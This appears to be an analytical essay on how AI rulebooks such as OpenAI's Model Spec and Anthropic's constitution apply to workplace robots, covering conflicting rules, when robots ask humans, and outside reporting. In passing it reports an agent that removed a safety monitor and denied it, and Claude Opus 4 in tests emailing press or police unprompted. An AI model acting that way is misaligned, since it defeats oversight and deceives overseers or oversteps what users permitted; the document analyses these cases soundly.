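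On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found the ranking essentially unchanged. However, in explaining the purpose of root rules, OpenAI now puts more emphasis on preventing models from breaking applicable laws or exposing private information, and less on preventing physical harm. Mowshowitz calls this a bad change. It is particularly a problem for robots, because the physical harms they cause are the hardest to undo.

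OpenAI also moved its rule on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so a user can explicitly override it. A robot's side effects might include knocking over a ladder on the way to a shelf. To partly compensate, OpenAI added a root rule that GPT must treat side effects as real, even in what looks like a test, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise.

The new version of the Model Spec has more on norms. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that "care" includes following relevant social and professional norms. This is a default, and developers and users can change most defaults (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026). A robot running on GPT should therefore avoid filming workers at prayer unless the deployer tells it to film them.

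OpenAI's privacy rules had mainly covered requests for information about people. For example, a model could give out a mayor's office number but not a personal one. The new version adds Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity. In an OpenAI example that KIberblick describes, a user once told the model that she was pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues. The same principle would stop a robot from passing on a packer's remark about her back, but it gives little guidance on whether the robot's microphone should have been on.

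Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action. Anthropic absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. It asks Claude to weigh the rule of law and individual privacy against other values, and to respect different ways of life. A business that builds on Claude may restrict what it does for users but may not turn it against them, for example by having it collect their data illegally. A packer who passes through the robot's camera view without instructing it isn't a user, so this protection doesn't clearly extend to her, though Claude should still consider her interests.

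OpenAI and Anthropic wrote these documents for chatbots and software agents, so a company that builds a robot on GPT or Claude has to write its own rules on filming, distance and pace. Google DeepMind's layered safety framework is meant for robots, but it deals mostly with physical harm and leaves customers to handle much of the legal compliance. Google's general terms require developers to comply with applicable law, including privacy law and local law.

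### A chatbot's chain of command on a factory floor

Rules for ranking instructions in a chat can have odd results when several people give orders to one robot. In the October 2025 Model Spec, a later instruction normally replaces an earlier one from the same level of authority. Suppose a robot's software passes everyone's spoken orders to the model as user messages. A manager tells the robot to film the loading bay, and then a packer tells it to stop. The robot would stop because the packer spoke last, and it would start filming again if the manager repeated the order. To prevent this, the robot's developer has to specify whose orders take priority.

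Under the same rules, images have no authority by default, which protects a model from malicious instructions hidden in a picture. A robot that sees a "no recording" sign should treat it as information rather than as an instruction, since anyone could have put it there. But the sign may be good evidence of a legal ban or a crew's norm, and the model should consider that evidence when it applies its rules on law and custom.

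The October 2025 version also told models to default to inaction when two root rules conflict. A chatbot that does nothing usually leaves the world as it was, but a robot that does nothing while standing in the doorway of an escape route keeps blocking the route.

### Rules from images and injury reports

Vendors can also write rules specifically for robots. In *AutoRT* (2024), Ahn and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave robots in office buildings a short "robot constitution", partly inspired by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The rules prohibited tasks involving people, animals or sharp objects. They suited robots collecting training data, but a warehouse robot that followed them couldn't hand a tote to a packer.

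In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), also at Google DeepMind, tried to get more detailed rules from data. They used language and image models to turn hospital injury reports and images of real scenes into undesirable situations that a robot might face, and then into rules for avoiding them. They also used the situations to write questions for the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests judgments about whether a given act is desirable.

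The first version of a rule was often too blunt, so Sermanet and colleagues had a model find situations in which the rule would give a bad result and rewrite it to allow for them. In an invented example, "never pick up a knife" would stop a robot from removing a knife that a child could reach. An amended rule might let the robot pick up the knife by the handle to move it out of reach. Sermanet and colleagues then compared constitutions of different lengths, since a short one leaves more to the model's interpretation and a long one may contain rules too specific to help in other situations.

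The best constitution, which was generated, reached an alignment rate of 84.3%, the share of questions on which the model's answers matched human judgements. It did better than human-written constitutions and than no constitution at all, which is good evidence that written rules can improve a model's choices. The model still disagreed with the human judges on 15.7% of questions, but that isn't the error rate to expect on a shift, because the benchmark concentrates on questionable acts and most of a robot's work is routine.

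The score depends partly on which people supplied the judgements that counted as right. Their countries could matter a great deal for questions about filming, touching someone's belongings or interrupting a conversation, though they matter little for whether to put a hand in a blender. Suppose 70% of the judges come from a country where 90% of people accept filming without notice, and 30% from one where 10% do. About 66% of the judges would accept it, so a majority vote would mark it as desirable. A robot that learned from that label would score perfectly on the question but offend most people in the second country.

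Moral judgements about machines vary between countries. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Awad and colleagues collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. People generally favoured the young over the old, but much less so in a group of mostly Asian countries. The participants were online volunteers and the crashes were hypothetical, so the experiment is weak evidence about what people would want from a robot at work. The variation is still a reason to recruit judges from every country where the robot will be sold and to report each country's answers separately.

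The injury reports are also American. They come from a surveillance system that uses emergency department records to track injuries linked to consumer products. Rules based on them should cover ladders and kitchen knives well, but will probably cover pallet trucks and conveyor belts less well. The reports also leave out objections that involve no injury, such as a works council's objection to a camera.

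### Contradictions inside a specification

A specification can also conflict with itself. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a model to choose between two legitimate values, such as helping a business and treating people fairly. They gave the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases.

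Zhang and colleagues also compared OpenAI's models with OpenAI's own specification, since divergence between companies could mean only that they want different things. Frequent violations were 5 to 13 times as common in cases where models disagreed strongly. Some of these cases exposed contradictions in the specification, for example between assuming that a user has good intentions and refusing requests that could cause harm. In others, the text was open to several readings. Three AI models that graded the answers for compliance agreed only moderately with each other, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A safety inspector checking a robot against the same kind of text would face the same uncertainty.

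*SpecEval* (2025) instead tested whether models follow the rules their own developers have published. It found compliance gaps of up to 20% across 16 models from six developers. Companies have since replaced those models and rewritten much of the text, so neither set of figures describes current systems. The underlying difficulty probably remains. OpenAI still says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples added in October 2026 have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

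A robot vendor could run a similar stress test before release. It would generate situations in which two of its rules seem to conflict, such as keeping an accident log and respecting privacy, and give each one to the model many times. Where the answers vary, someone should rewrite or rank the rules.

### The case for the same rules everywhere

The best practical argument for a fixed specification is that the vendor has only one set of behaviour to test. A robot with ten settings and three options for each has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible configurations, too many to run a full safety trial on each. With one configuration, testing in one country also provides evidence about how the robot will behave in others.

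This advantage lasts only while the text stays the same. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list updates to the Model Spec in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, before the reorganisation in October. That makes five versions in less than 14 months. A robot vendor that changed its rules this often would have to keep repeating its tests, and an update that created a new hazard could count as a substantial modification under EU machinery law. The vendor could avoid much of this by freezing the version in each robot and releasing changes on a published schedule.

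A fixed rule is also harder for a site manager to get around. A robot that defers to local law will log idle time in Germany if the works council has agreed, so a manager can falsely claim that it has, and the robot may be unable to check. If the specification prohibits the log everywhere, the claim makes no difference, because the rule doesn't depend on local facts.

Workers benefit from this predictability. An agency worker who moves between three warehouses, or a technician who services robots in four countries, can learn one set of rules. A card on the robot's chest could read "This robot never stores sound", and that would be true at every site. If the robot were designed to defer to local law, an accurate card would have to refer workers to the local statute.

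All of this assumes that the robot does what its specification requires. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A vendor that promises identical conduct needs both a clear specification and evidence that its robots follow it, such as results from regular checks at working sites.

### Who wrote the rules, and for whom

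In a democracy, law has a stronger claim to legitimacy than a vendor's rules. Vendors have tried to make their rules more legitimate by consulting the public. OpenAI gathered comments through what it calls collective alignment, and it has asked people where they disagree with the new Model Spec. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang and colleagues had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a model. Only about half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, so consultation can change the rules. But a sample of Americans doesn't represent a crew in Kecskemét, and the vendor still decides what to do with the answers.

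A vendor can build its own country's habits into a robot without noticing. Suppose a Californian company has its robot address everyone by first name because its staff regard this as friendly. Some workers in Japan or Germany would find it disrespectful. No law forbids it and nobody is in danger, so Donaldson and Dunfee would leave the choice to each community, as part of its "moral free space". A specification that settles the question for every site takes that choice away with no safety benefit.

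A robot that follows fixed rules can also break the law. A vendor can avoid many violations by writing each rule to satisfy the strictest country where it sells robots. This works only when complying with the strictest law also satisfies the others. If one country requires employers to keep footage of an accident for a year and another requires them to delete it within a month, no single retention period satisfies both.

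Writing the specification to fit the strictest country's law also lets one legislature set the rules for other countries. If a country banned robots from recording safety data, a vendor that followed the ban worldwide would make accidents harder to investigate in places whose voters wanted the records.

When a fixed rule breaks the law, the deployer is likely to bear at least some of the consequences, even though it didn't write the rule. AI companies warn customers about this. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), for example, state that the company's rules are "no substitute for legal requirements, professional duties, or ethical obligations". If a vendor won't let a deployer change an unlawful setting, the deployer has to either break the law or return the robot.

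### A fixed core with local settings

Defenders of fixed specifications can reply that the vendor need only fix a core of rules that apply everywhere and can leave other choices to each site. OpenAI adopted a version of this approach for its consumer products in 2025. It could change a product's guidelines to suit a country, but could change higher-ranked rules only where the law required it.

The robot may do only what both the core and the site's settings permit. Local settings can therefore make the robot stricter but can never allow an act that the core forbids. If the core forbids carrying a load over someone's head, a manager can't authorise it by editing the settings. The settings could still be dangerous if they removed an option needed in an emergency, so the vendor should prevent them from disabling the robot's ability to stop, move clear of an exit or call for help.

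Adding settings makes a robot harder to test than one with a single configuration, but testing is still feasible. With ten settings of three options each, a vendor can test every option separately in 30 trials. Testing every combination of options from any two settings takes at most 405 configurations, because there are 45 pairs of settings with nine combinations each. These tests would miss a fault that appears only when three particular options are combined. The vendor can reduce that risk by keeping settings for sound or forms of address separate from the software that controls movement.

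In the recording case, the result depends on which part of the specification covers sound.

| Specification | At a site that forbids audio recording | At a site that allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep the sound | The robot breaks the law all shift | Engineers get the full record |
| Never keep the sound | The robot obeys the ban | Engineers lose evidence they could lawfully have had |
| Keep a safety log without speech, and let the site decide on sound | The robot obeys the ban if the setting is right | Engineers get sound if the site chooses to keep it |

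The third specification does best, but only because the vendor put the right rule in the core. If the core required "a sound recording of every shift", no local setting could make the robot lawful at this site. The vendor should therefore state the purpose in the core and let local settings determine the means wherever more than one would achieve that purpose.

If the robot arrives with sound storage on and the installer forgets to change the setting, the site gets the same illegal recordings as under the first specification. Storage should therefore be off until the deployer turns it on. The robot could first require the deployer to enter the site's address and the approver's name, and in Germany it could also require a second key held by the works council. The deployer could still enter false information, but this would leave a record with a person's name on it.

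The approval should expire when the robot moves. A deployer might lawfully store sound at one warehouse and then lend the robot to another across the border. If the robot keeps the old setting, it will start recording people who never agreed to it, in a country whose law nobody has checked. If it returned to the strictest setting at each new address, the second site would go without some sound until someone there approved it.

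## Designs that ask a human

Some robots are designed to refer a conflict to a person and stay in a safe state until someone answers. At the German site, for example, such a robot would tell someone that the manager's order to log idle time needs the works council's agreement, and wait for an answer before starting the log. The robot then doesn't have to rank law, specification and custom by itself, but its designers still have to decide when it should ask, and whom.

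### When asking pays

Suppose a robot would choose wrongly with probability p and the person it asks would choose wrongly with probability q. A wrong choice costs L, and asking costs c. Acting alone then costs pL on average, and asking costs qL + c. The robot should ask when

(p − q)L > c

Suppose a robot has to decide whether a pallet may stand in a corridor overnight. It gets such decisions wrong 10% of the time, and the shift supervisor gets them wrong 4% of the time. A wrong choice costs €5,000 and a question costs €20. Asking avoids an expected loss of 0.06 × €5,000 = €300 for €20, so the robot should ask. Asking would still be worthwhile if the supervisor were wrong 9.5% of the time. But if a wrong choice cost only €50, asking would avoid an expected loss of €3, which is less than the €20 the question costs.

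Asking can do harm when the helper has a stake in the answer. Suppose the supervisor has nowhere else to put the pallet and gets a bonus for keeping the line moving, and so approves putting it in the corridor too readily. If q rises to 30%, asking costs €1,520 on average, three times as much as acting alone. In that case, the robot should decide by itself or ask someone else.

How disruptive a question is depends on how busy the helper is. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several software agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time. While a question is pending, an agent can continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. It can also search existing records, and it withdraws the question if the search succeeds. Similarly, a robot could move other pallets and check the site's fire plan while it waits. Without such measures, a supervisor quickly runs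 out of time. If twelve robots each ask five one-minute questions an hour, answering them takes the whole hour.

The formula works only if people agree on the right answer, because otherwise nobody can count the errors. The fire plan settles where the pallet may stand, but nothing comparable settles whether the robot should keep the idle-time log in California, where the log is probably lawful. The manager and the packers would disagree about that, so a robot that kept the log might be wrong 5% of the time by the manager's count and 90% by the packers'. Choosing which of them the robot asks therefore largely determines the answer it gets.

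Some answers also change what the robot may do. A German works council can make a limited log lawful by agreeing to it, which a manager's opinion that the log is fine can't do. Because the council is giving permission rather than estimating a fact, q doesn't describe its answer. Designers should therefore send questions of fact to someone well informed, and questions of permission to whoever has the power to give it.

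### How a robot can tell that it is unsure

Language models can be confidently wrong, so telling a robot to ask whenever it is unsure doesn't guarantee much. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit, Bodrova and colleagues, 2023) offers a more exact method based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's scores into a set of options with a known chance of including the right one. In one example, a robot is told to put "the bowl" in a microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one.

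The model first proposes several next steps and scores each one. The designer sets a cutoff for these scores using earlier situations in which people have marked the right step. With 99 such situations and a target of 90%, the designer lists the scores that the model gave to the right steps, from highest to lowest, and uses the 90th as the cutoff. If that score is 0.15, then in a new situation the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.15. If the model scores the yard at 0.70, the north aisle at 0.20 and waiting at 0.10, the robot asks a person to choose between the yard and the north aisle. If the yard scores 0.92 and nothing else reaches 0.15, the robot takes the yard without asking.

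On average, the set is guaranteed to include the right step in at least 90% of new situations. If people always pick the right step when the robot asks, the robot will also act correctly at least that often. The guarantee holds only if the new situations and the earlier ones are like random draws from one pool, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. A robot calibrated in California and moved to Germany no longer meets this condition because some of the right steps have changed, even if the aisles look the same and the scores are just as high.

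The guarantee is also an average over all situations. If rules conflict in 2% of them, a robot could get every conflict wrong and still reach 90% overall. A vendor could calibrate separately on conflicts, but people would first have to mark the right step in each. In a true conflict every step breaks a rule, so those people would be marking the step that fits their own ranking of the rules.

### Tests of whether robots ask

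Google DeepMind released a test called ASIMOV-Agentic alongside Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. According to Parada, it measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe calls to its tools, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a human to intervene when it is uncertain. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey from the group Grid Robotics, adds that the test covers payload and reach limits and decisions about whether to stop or continue. For instance, a robot told to lift a crate too heavy for its arm should decline or ask a human.

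Neither of Google DeepMind's launch posts gives a score on ASIMOV-Agentic, or rates of missed and needless requests for help. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, notes that the company put those results in a separate safety report. Utomo also reproduces the launch charts' scores on simpler tests. Gemini Robotics ER 2 followed 97.9% of safety instructions, compared with 47.2% for the April version, and scored 93.0% on detecting people within a metre. A robot can do well on both tests without ever deciding to ask for help.

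Tests of software agents give a better idea of how well models judge when to ask. On *HiL Bench*, models solved 75–89% of tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but 4–24% when details were missing and they had to judge when to ask for them. The benchmark scores both the share of an agent's questions that were necessary and the share of necessary questions that it asked, and no model did well on both. Training on that score improved a mid-sized model, so vendors can probably teach the skill.

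*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits. On information tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model asked in more than 5%. Across all models and tasks, only 24% of the 609 questions concerned something the user had left out. Another 53% concerned something the user had already said, and 23% had nothing to do with the user's requirements. In 9% of cases, the simulated user's answer contradicted the task, and those runs scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the other runs with answers.

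Robots must also work out what they cannot see. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a test in which the best of the leading models recognised 42.79% of the questions that were unanswerable from the available observations, while people recognised 91.17%.

A model may also recognise a problem and carry on. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) tests software agents for this by giving them tasks that turn out to be blocked. Changing the software around the model to make agents act on the problems they recognised had limited success on new tasks, and selecting changes only for how they handled blocked tasks could make agents worse at feasible ones. Robots may be more prone to carrying on. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes an experiment in which six leading models refused 72% of requests in text but refused in only 18% of trials when controlling a real robot.

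No published test seems to cover conflicts between rules. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* matches eight safety abilities, such as recognising risks and stopping in time, to existing tests, but doesn't include choosing between conflicting rules among those abilities. *ARC* (2026) objects that ASIMOV-Agentic doesn't address what a particular robot is authorised to do at a particular site. *ARC* promotes its own compliance scheme to fill the gap, but the objection is consistent with Google DeepMind's description of the test. A vendor could write a test of rule conflicts with 100 cases where the rules truly conflict and 100 where they differ but the robot can follow them all. The vendor would record a missed request each time the robot didn't ask a human about a true conflict, and a needless request each time it asked about rules it could follow together.

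### Which human to ask

The nearest person to ask is usually the supervisor, who knows the work and can answer quickly. A helper's knowledge makes a large difference. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) compared responses to the same 321 requests for help from people with expert information and people with only a novice's information. Only the experts succeeded on 80 requests, and only the novices succeeded on 26. A robot shouldn't assume that its helper has the same information it does, so when it asks about the idle-time log, it should name the rule at issue and say what it will do if nobody answers.

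Four kinds of people could plausibly settle a conflict. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Person asked | What they can settle | Stake in the answer | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | How to do the work | Output targets | Minutes |
| Worker representative | What workers accept and, in some countries, what the employer may introduce | Workers' privacy, pace and jobs | Days to months |
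| Vendor | What the specification means, and exceptions to it | Keeping the customer and avoiding liability | Hours to days |
| Regulator | How it will apply the law | Little in any one site's output | Weeks or longer |

In the idle-time case, the supervisor on duty may be the manager who gave the order. If the robot objects that the log may be unlawful and the manager tells it to go ahead, the robot has learned only that the manager meant the order. This can be worse than not asking, because the deployer now has a record that a human reviewed and approved the log.

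A sensible rule would bar the person who gave a disputed order from settling the dispute. In Germany the robot should refer the question to the works council, and in Italy to the union representatives or, if they don't agree, the labour inspectorate. California gives no comparable body a say over an ordinary log, so the deployer would have to name someone, such as a privacy officer or a worker elected by the crew.

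Representatives have interests too. A works council might withhold agreement to a camera as a bargaining tactic during pay talks. Where the law gives the council that power, the robot has to accept its decision. That power doesn't mean the council should also decide routine matters, such as which aisle the robot uses. Before delivery, the vendor and deployer can draw up a list that assigns each subject to a person and a deputy.

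The list should apply even when a manager finds the questions annoying. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a small model that sorts a software agent's proposed actions into "execute", "ask" or "refuse" and adapts to what it remembers about the user. This would suit a personal assistant whose user is tired of confirming the same purchase. But in a warehouse, a manager who approved every monitoring request could train the robot to stop asking about monitoring. The robot should learn a manager's preferences only on subjects the manager has the authority to decide.

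Regulators are the least biased people to ask on most questions, but they can't answer during a shift. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority has up to eight weeks to advise a company that consults it about high-risk processing, and can take six more weeks in complex cases. The deployer should consult the regulator before installation and store the answer where the robot can use it.

### When there is no time to ask

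In the separation case, a packer walking at 1.6 metres per second covers the 1.3-metre safety distance in about 0.8 seconds, which is less time than a supervisor would need to look up. The reasoning model may also be too slow. Utomo reports that the streaming version of Gemini Robotics ER 2 accepts one camera image per second, and the packer can walk 1.6 metres between images.

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes an experiment that shows how much such delays matter. Eight models had to complete difficult routes in a simulated city. When the simulation paused while the models were thinking, they finished safely in 19.8% of runs. When it kept running, they did so in 0.7%, and collisions were 12.3 times as common. Simulations can hide other difficulties too. In *LEASH* (2026), robots controlled by general-purpose models struggled to do their tasks around real people, although they coped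 smoothly with similar scenes in simulation.

The safety controller has to stop the robot without asking anyone. The robot may also be able to restart without asking. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 halted a humanoid when someone was nearby, then resumed work by itself once the area was clear.

People still need to decide how the robot should handle the crew's habit of stepping close to it, but that decision isn't urgent. After a few shifts, the robot could report that it stops about 60 times a shift at one bench and ask whether to slow down there or take another route. The integrator can test the options and answer once. Other urgent conflicts are just as foreseeable. For example, the deployer can ask the fire officer in advance what a robot should do if it is in a doorway when the fire alarm sounds.

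### What happens while the robot waits

A robot has to stop safely before it can wait for an answer. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* warns that after sending a command to cancel a movement, the software must confirm that the movement has ended and that the body is in a suitable holding position before it starts anything else. A humanoid would fall over if it simply switched off.

Even a physically safe wait can favour one side. While the robot waits for a ruling on the idle-time log, it must either keep the log, as the manager wants, or not keep it, as the workers want. If the ruling takes three months, one side gets its way for three months, which gives it a reason to delay.

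The best default is usually the action that is easiest to undo. If the robot starts the log a month late, the manager loses a month of data, but if it starts too early, a worker may already have received a warning based on an unlawful record. The robot should therefore not log while it waits. The same reasoning supports keeping footage of an accident, if the law allows it, because nobody can recover a deleted file. The robot could lock the file until someone with authority decides who may open it.

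The test is hard to apply to the organiser case. Suppose a robot that normally deletes canteen footage after an hour hears that a government order may be coming, and asks whether to keep deleting. If it keeps deleting while it waits, the footage will be gone before anyone answers. If it pauses, it builds up the archive that could identify the organisers. Someone has to decide before the robot enters the canteen whether it should keep deleting footage while it waits for an answer.

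A robot also loses working time while it waits for answers. Ten questions a shift, with a six-minute wait for each, would idle it for an hour. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites an estimate that stopping and resetting a robot at every predicted failure is not worthwhile if the detector's false-alarm rate exceeds 2.0–3.3%. A question is usually less disruptive than a reset, so a higher rate is acceptable for a robot that asks a human. But if three questions in four were needless, as in *PersonaCUABench*, a supervisor would soon approve them without reading them. Each question should have a deadline, a deputy who receives it if the supervisor doesn't answer, and a default action that everyone affected knows in advance.

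### Remote operators

Some companies have remote workers handle a robot's problems. Rest of World reported that the shelf-stocking robots in Tokyo needed help from their operators in Manila about 4% of the time. It also reported that the operators earned roughly $250 to $315 a month, and that controlling a robot through a headset for long sessions could make them dizzy.

About 60 operators cover more than 300 shops. Three equal shifts would put 20 on duty at once, each responsible for at least 15 robots. If each robot needs help 4% of the time, independently of the others, two or more of an operator's 15 robots will need it at the same moment about 12% of the time. At least one of them will have to wait, so a robot that relies on a remote operator also needs a good safe state to wait in.

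People are still better than action models at much of the physical work. Utomo reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 succeeded 60.0% of the time when it directed a real robot's action model and 74.0% when it directed a person operating the robot remotely.

Being able to control a robot remotely doesn't qualify someone to settle a conflict of rules. Remote operators see what the cameras show, which may include customers' faces but won't include the collective agreement or what the crew decided last week. They may have learned different rules where they live. They may also feel unable to refuse an order from the site, particularly if their employer is a contractor that could lose the account. Their answers about recording or escape routes could be as wrong as the advice that led the Waymo car past a stopped school bus. Deployers should use remote operators for problems such as dropped cans and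 jammed grippers, and send questions about rules to people with authority at the site.

### Reporting outside the company

Sometimes everyone the robot could ask inside the company is involved in the violation or afraid to act. The robot could then contact an inspector or the police without permission, but the AI companies' published specifications discourage this. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec told models not to make enforcing law or morality a goal of their own, and gave whistleblowing as an example. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution accepts that Claude could in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders after exhausting other options. For now, it tells Claude to rule out unauthorised reporting because Claude's judgement isn't good enough, mistakes could be serious and society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

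In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4, when told to take initiative in tests, sometimes emailed the press or law enforcement about apparent wrongdoing by its users. That model is old, but the tests show what a capable system may do if its vendor hasn't decided how it should respond to apparent wrongdoing. The wrongdoing was invented, so a person with a grudge could have planted the same evidence.

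The case for letting robots report hazards to an inspector is strongest where workers are afraid to. A robot doesn't lose shifts for reporting a missing machine guard, and its log can show when the guard went missing. Reporting to the manager achieves nothing if the manager is the offender. A deployer that knew its robots might call an inspector would also have more reason to fix the guard.

However, a robot sees only part of what happens, so it may make a false report because it doesn't know, for example, that the inspector has already approved a temporary guard. If 10,000 robots each made one false report a year, investigating those reports would take inspectorates' time from real complaints. Workers who thought a robot might report them could avoid it or cover its cameras. Some workers, such as those without valid work permits, have more to fear from a report than their employer does.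 In a country that bans independent unions, a robot that reported every violation of the law would report union organisers.

These objections apply mainly to robots that decide for themselves what to report and to whom, and are much weaker when the law specifies both. American employers must notify OSHA of a work-related death within eight hours, and of an amputation or a hospital admission within 24. A robot could alert the responsible manager and the workers' safety representative at the same time and preserve the relevant log, so that the manager couldn't quietly let the deadline pass.

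Legislators could go further and require the robot to send the notice itself. Since 2018, new car models in the EU have had to include eCall, which automatically contacts the emergency services after a serious crash and sends them a small, fixed set of data, including the car's location. A similar rule for robots could cover serious injuries without relying on a reasoning model to judge who had broken the law.

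## The four cases compared, and designs that combine the three

A vendor can choose between the three designs by comparing what each would do in the same four cases. The table assumes a fixed specification that requires sound recording, prohibits logging individual workers' idle time, sets one stopping distance, and forbids helping anyone identify union organisers.

| Case | Design | What the robot does | Who bears the cost | Where the design fails |
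|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Law-deferring | Stores no sound where the law forbids it | Engineers, who lose evidence | The law is unclear about short buffers |
| Recording | Fixed specification | Stores sound everywhere | Workers, and the deployer who answers for the offence | Every site with a ban |
| Recording | Escalating | Stores nothing until someone answers | The deployer, who waits | The person asked has no power to permit recording |
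| Idle time | Law-deferring | Refuses in Germany without the works council's agreement, but usually logs in California | Californian workers | Places with weak law |
| Idle time | Fixed specification | Refuses everywhere | Managers, who lose data they could lawfully have | Sites where workers have agreed to a limited log |
| Idle time | Escalating | Waits for an answer | Workers, if a manager answers | The manager who gave the order settles the dispute |
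| Separation | Law-deferring | Keeps a distance that meets the law | The integrator, who has to work it out | The law seldom gives a number |
| Separation | Fixed specification | Stops at every close pass | The deployer, in lost time | Nobody can adapt the distance to the bench |
| Separation | Escalating | Stops, then asks about the bench | The supervisor, who has to answer | No time to ask about a single approach |
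| Organiser | Law-deferring | Hands over the footage | The organisers | Unjust law |
| Organiser | Fixed specification | Refuses to help | The site manager, who may face arrest | Staff can copy the files themselves |
| Organiser | Escalating | Keeps the footage and asks | The organisers, if the deployer obeys | Everyone it could ask is under the same order |

The separation case is the easiest because the safety controller stops the robot under all three designs, which differ mainly in how much working time the deployer loses. In the other three cases, the robot holds or collects information about people, and the people harmed often had no part in choosing the design.

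The table also shows that a design can fail by acting too late. Suppose the robot in the recording case arrives with its 30-second sound buffer switched on. A law-deferring robot can switch the buffer off before its first shift if someone has entered the site's address. A fixed-specification robot leaves it on and saves an unlawful recording at the first collision. An escalating robot should ask at installation, because if it waits until a conflict has arisen, it will ask after the collision, when the recording already exists.

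### Obeying the strictest rule

One simple way to combine the three sources is to obey the strictest rule. This works when one rule permits only acts that the others also permit, as with two speed limits. A robot can satisfy any number of upper limits by obeying the lowest, or any number of lower limits by obeying the highest.

The principle can fail when some rules set a minimum and others a maximum. A robot can satisfy them all only if the highest minimum is no greater than the lowest maximum. Suppose a safety rule requires the robot to save at least the last 10 seconds of video before an emergency stop, so that investigators can see what caused it, but a privacy rule forbids keeping images of workers for more than 2 seconds. A longer recording is stricter for safety and a shorter one is stricter for privacy, so the robot can't choose a length by following the strictest rule. If the privacy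 rule allowed 15 seconds, any length from 10 to 15 seconds would satisfy both.

The EU's posted-worker rules use a clearer test, based on which terms are more favourable to the worker. A designer can use it to decide whom to protect, but it doesn't help when workers' interests differ. After an accident, the injured worker may need the video as evidence, while a colleague in the background wants the deployer to delete it.

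### A fixed ranking of sources

Another approach is to rank the sources once, with human rights and life first, then law, then the vendor's specification, then workplace norms. In the fire-alarm case, a robot blocking an escape route would then move carefully out of the doorway, even though its specification requires it to stand still.

The ranking works badly when a small gain in a higher tier causes a large loss in a lower one. Suppose that filming a warehouse constantly would cut fatal accidents from 2.0 to 1.9 per million shifts, because engineers could learn from near misses. Life ranks above law, so the robot would film everyone regardless of the law on cameras. A defender could reply that privacy is also a human right and belongs in the top tier, but then life and privacy would rank equally, and the ranking couldn't be used to decide between them.

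A threshold can prevent the top rule from deciding everything. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, proposes this for self-driving cars. Each rule has a measure of risk, ρ, and a threshold, γ, and an option's score under the rule is

max(ρ − γ, 0)

If the threshold is 5 deaths per million shifts, filming and not filming both score zero, so the robot follows the next rule, the law. If filming cut the risk from 20 to 4, not filming would score 15 and filming zero, so the robot would film. To use this method, someone must decide how much risk of death is acceptable and choose a risk measure, such as the average harm or the average of the worst 10% of outcomes. The choice of measure can change the answer when serious accidents are rare.

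Another weakness of ranking by source is that every source contains both trivial and important rules. Suppose the specification tells the robot to announce itself aloud whenever it enters a room, and workers at prayer have asked for silence. The ranking puts the specification first, so the robot interrupts them, even though a flashing light would warn them just as well. A better ranking would compare what each rule protects.

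### Whether lawyers' maxims carry over

Lawyers traditionally resolve conflicts between rules with three maxims: the higher rule prevails over the lower, the later over the earlier, and the specific over the general. These work well inside one legal system, where the rules come from related authorities, but a robot's rules come from sources that may have no authority over each other.

The maxim that a higher rule overrides a lower one carries over best. In the country that passed it, a statute outranks a vendor's specification, just as a constitution outranks a statute. But neither German nor Californian law is higher than the other, so the maxim can't settle a conflict between them.

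The "later" maxim assumes that the author of the new rule had the power to repeal the old one. A vendor's Tuesday update can replace its Monday specification, but it can't repeal an older statute. A manager can cancel their own order from last week but not the collective agreement.

The maxim that a specific rule overrides a general one relies on a guess about what the author meant. If a vendor writes "carry no passengers" and also "carry an injured worker if the building is on fire", it presumably meant the second rule as an exception to the first. We can't presume this when the rules have different authors. An order to log idle minutes at station four on Thursdays is much more specific than Germany's Works Constitution Act, but the manager who gave it has no power to make exceptions to the Act.

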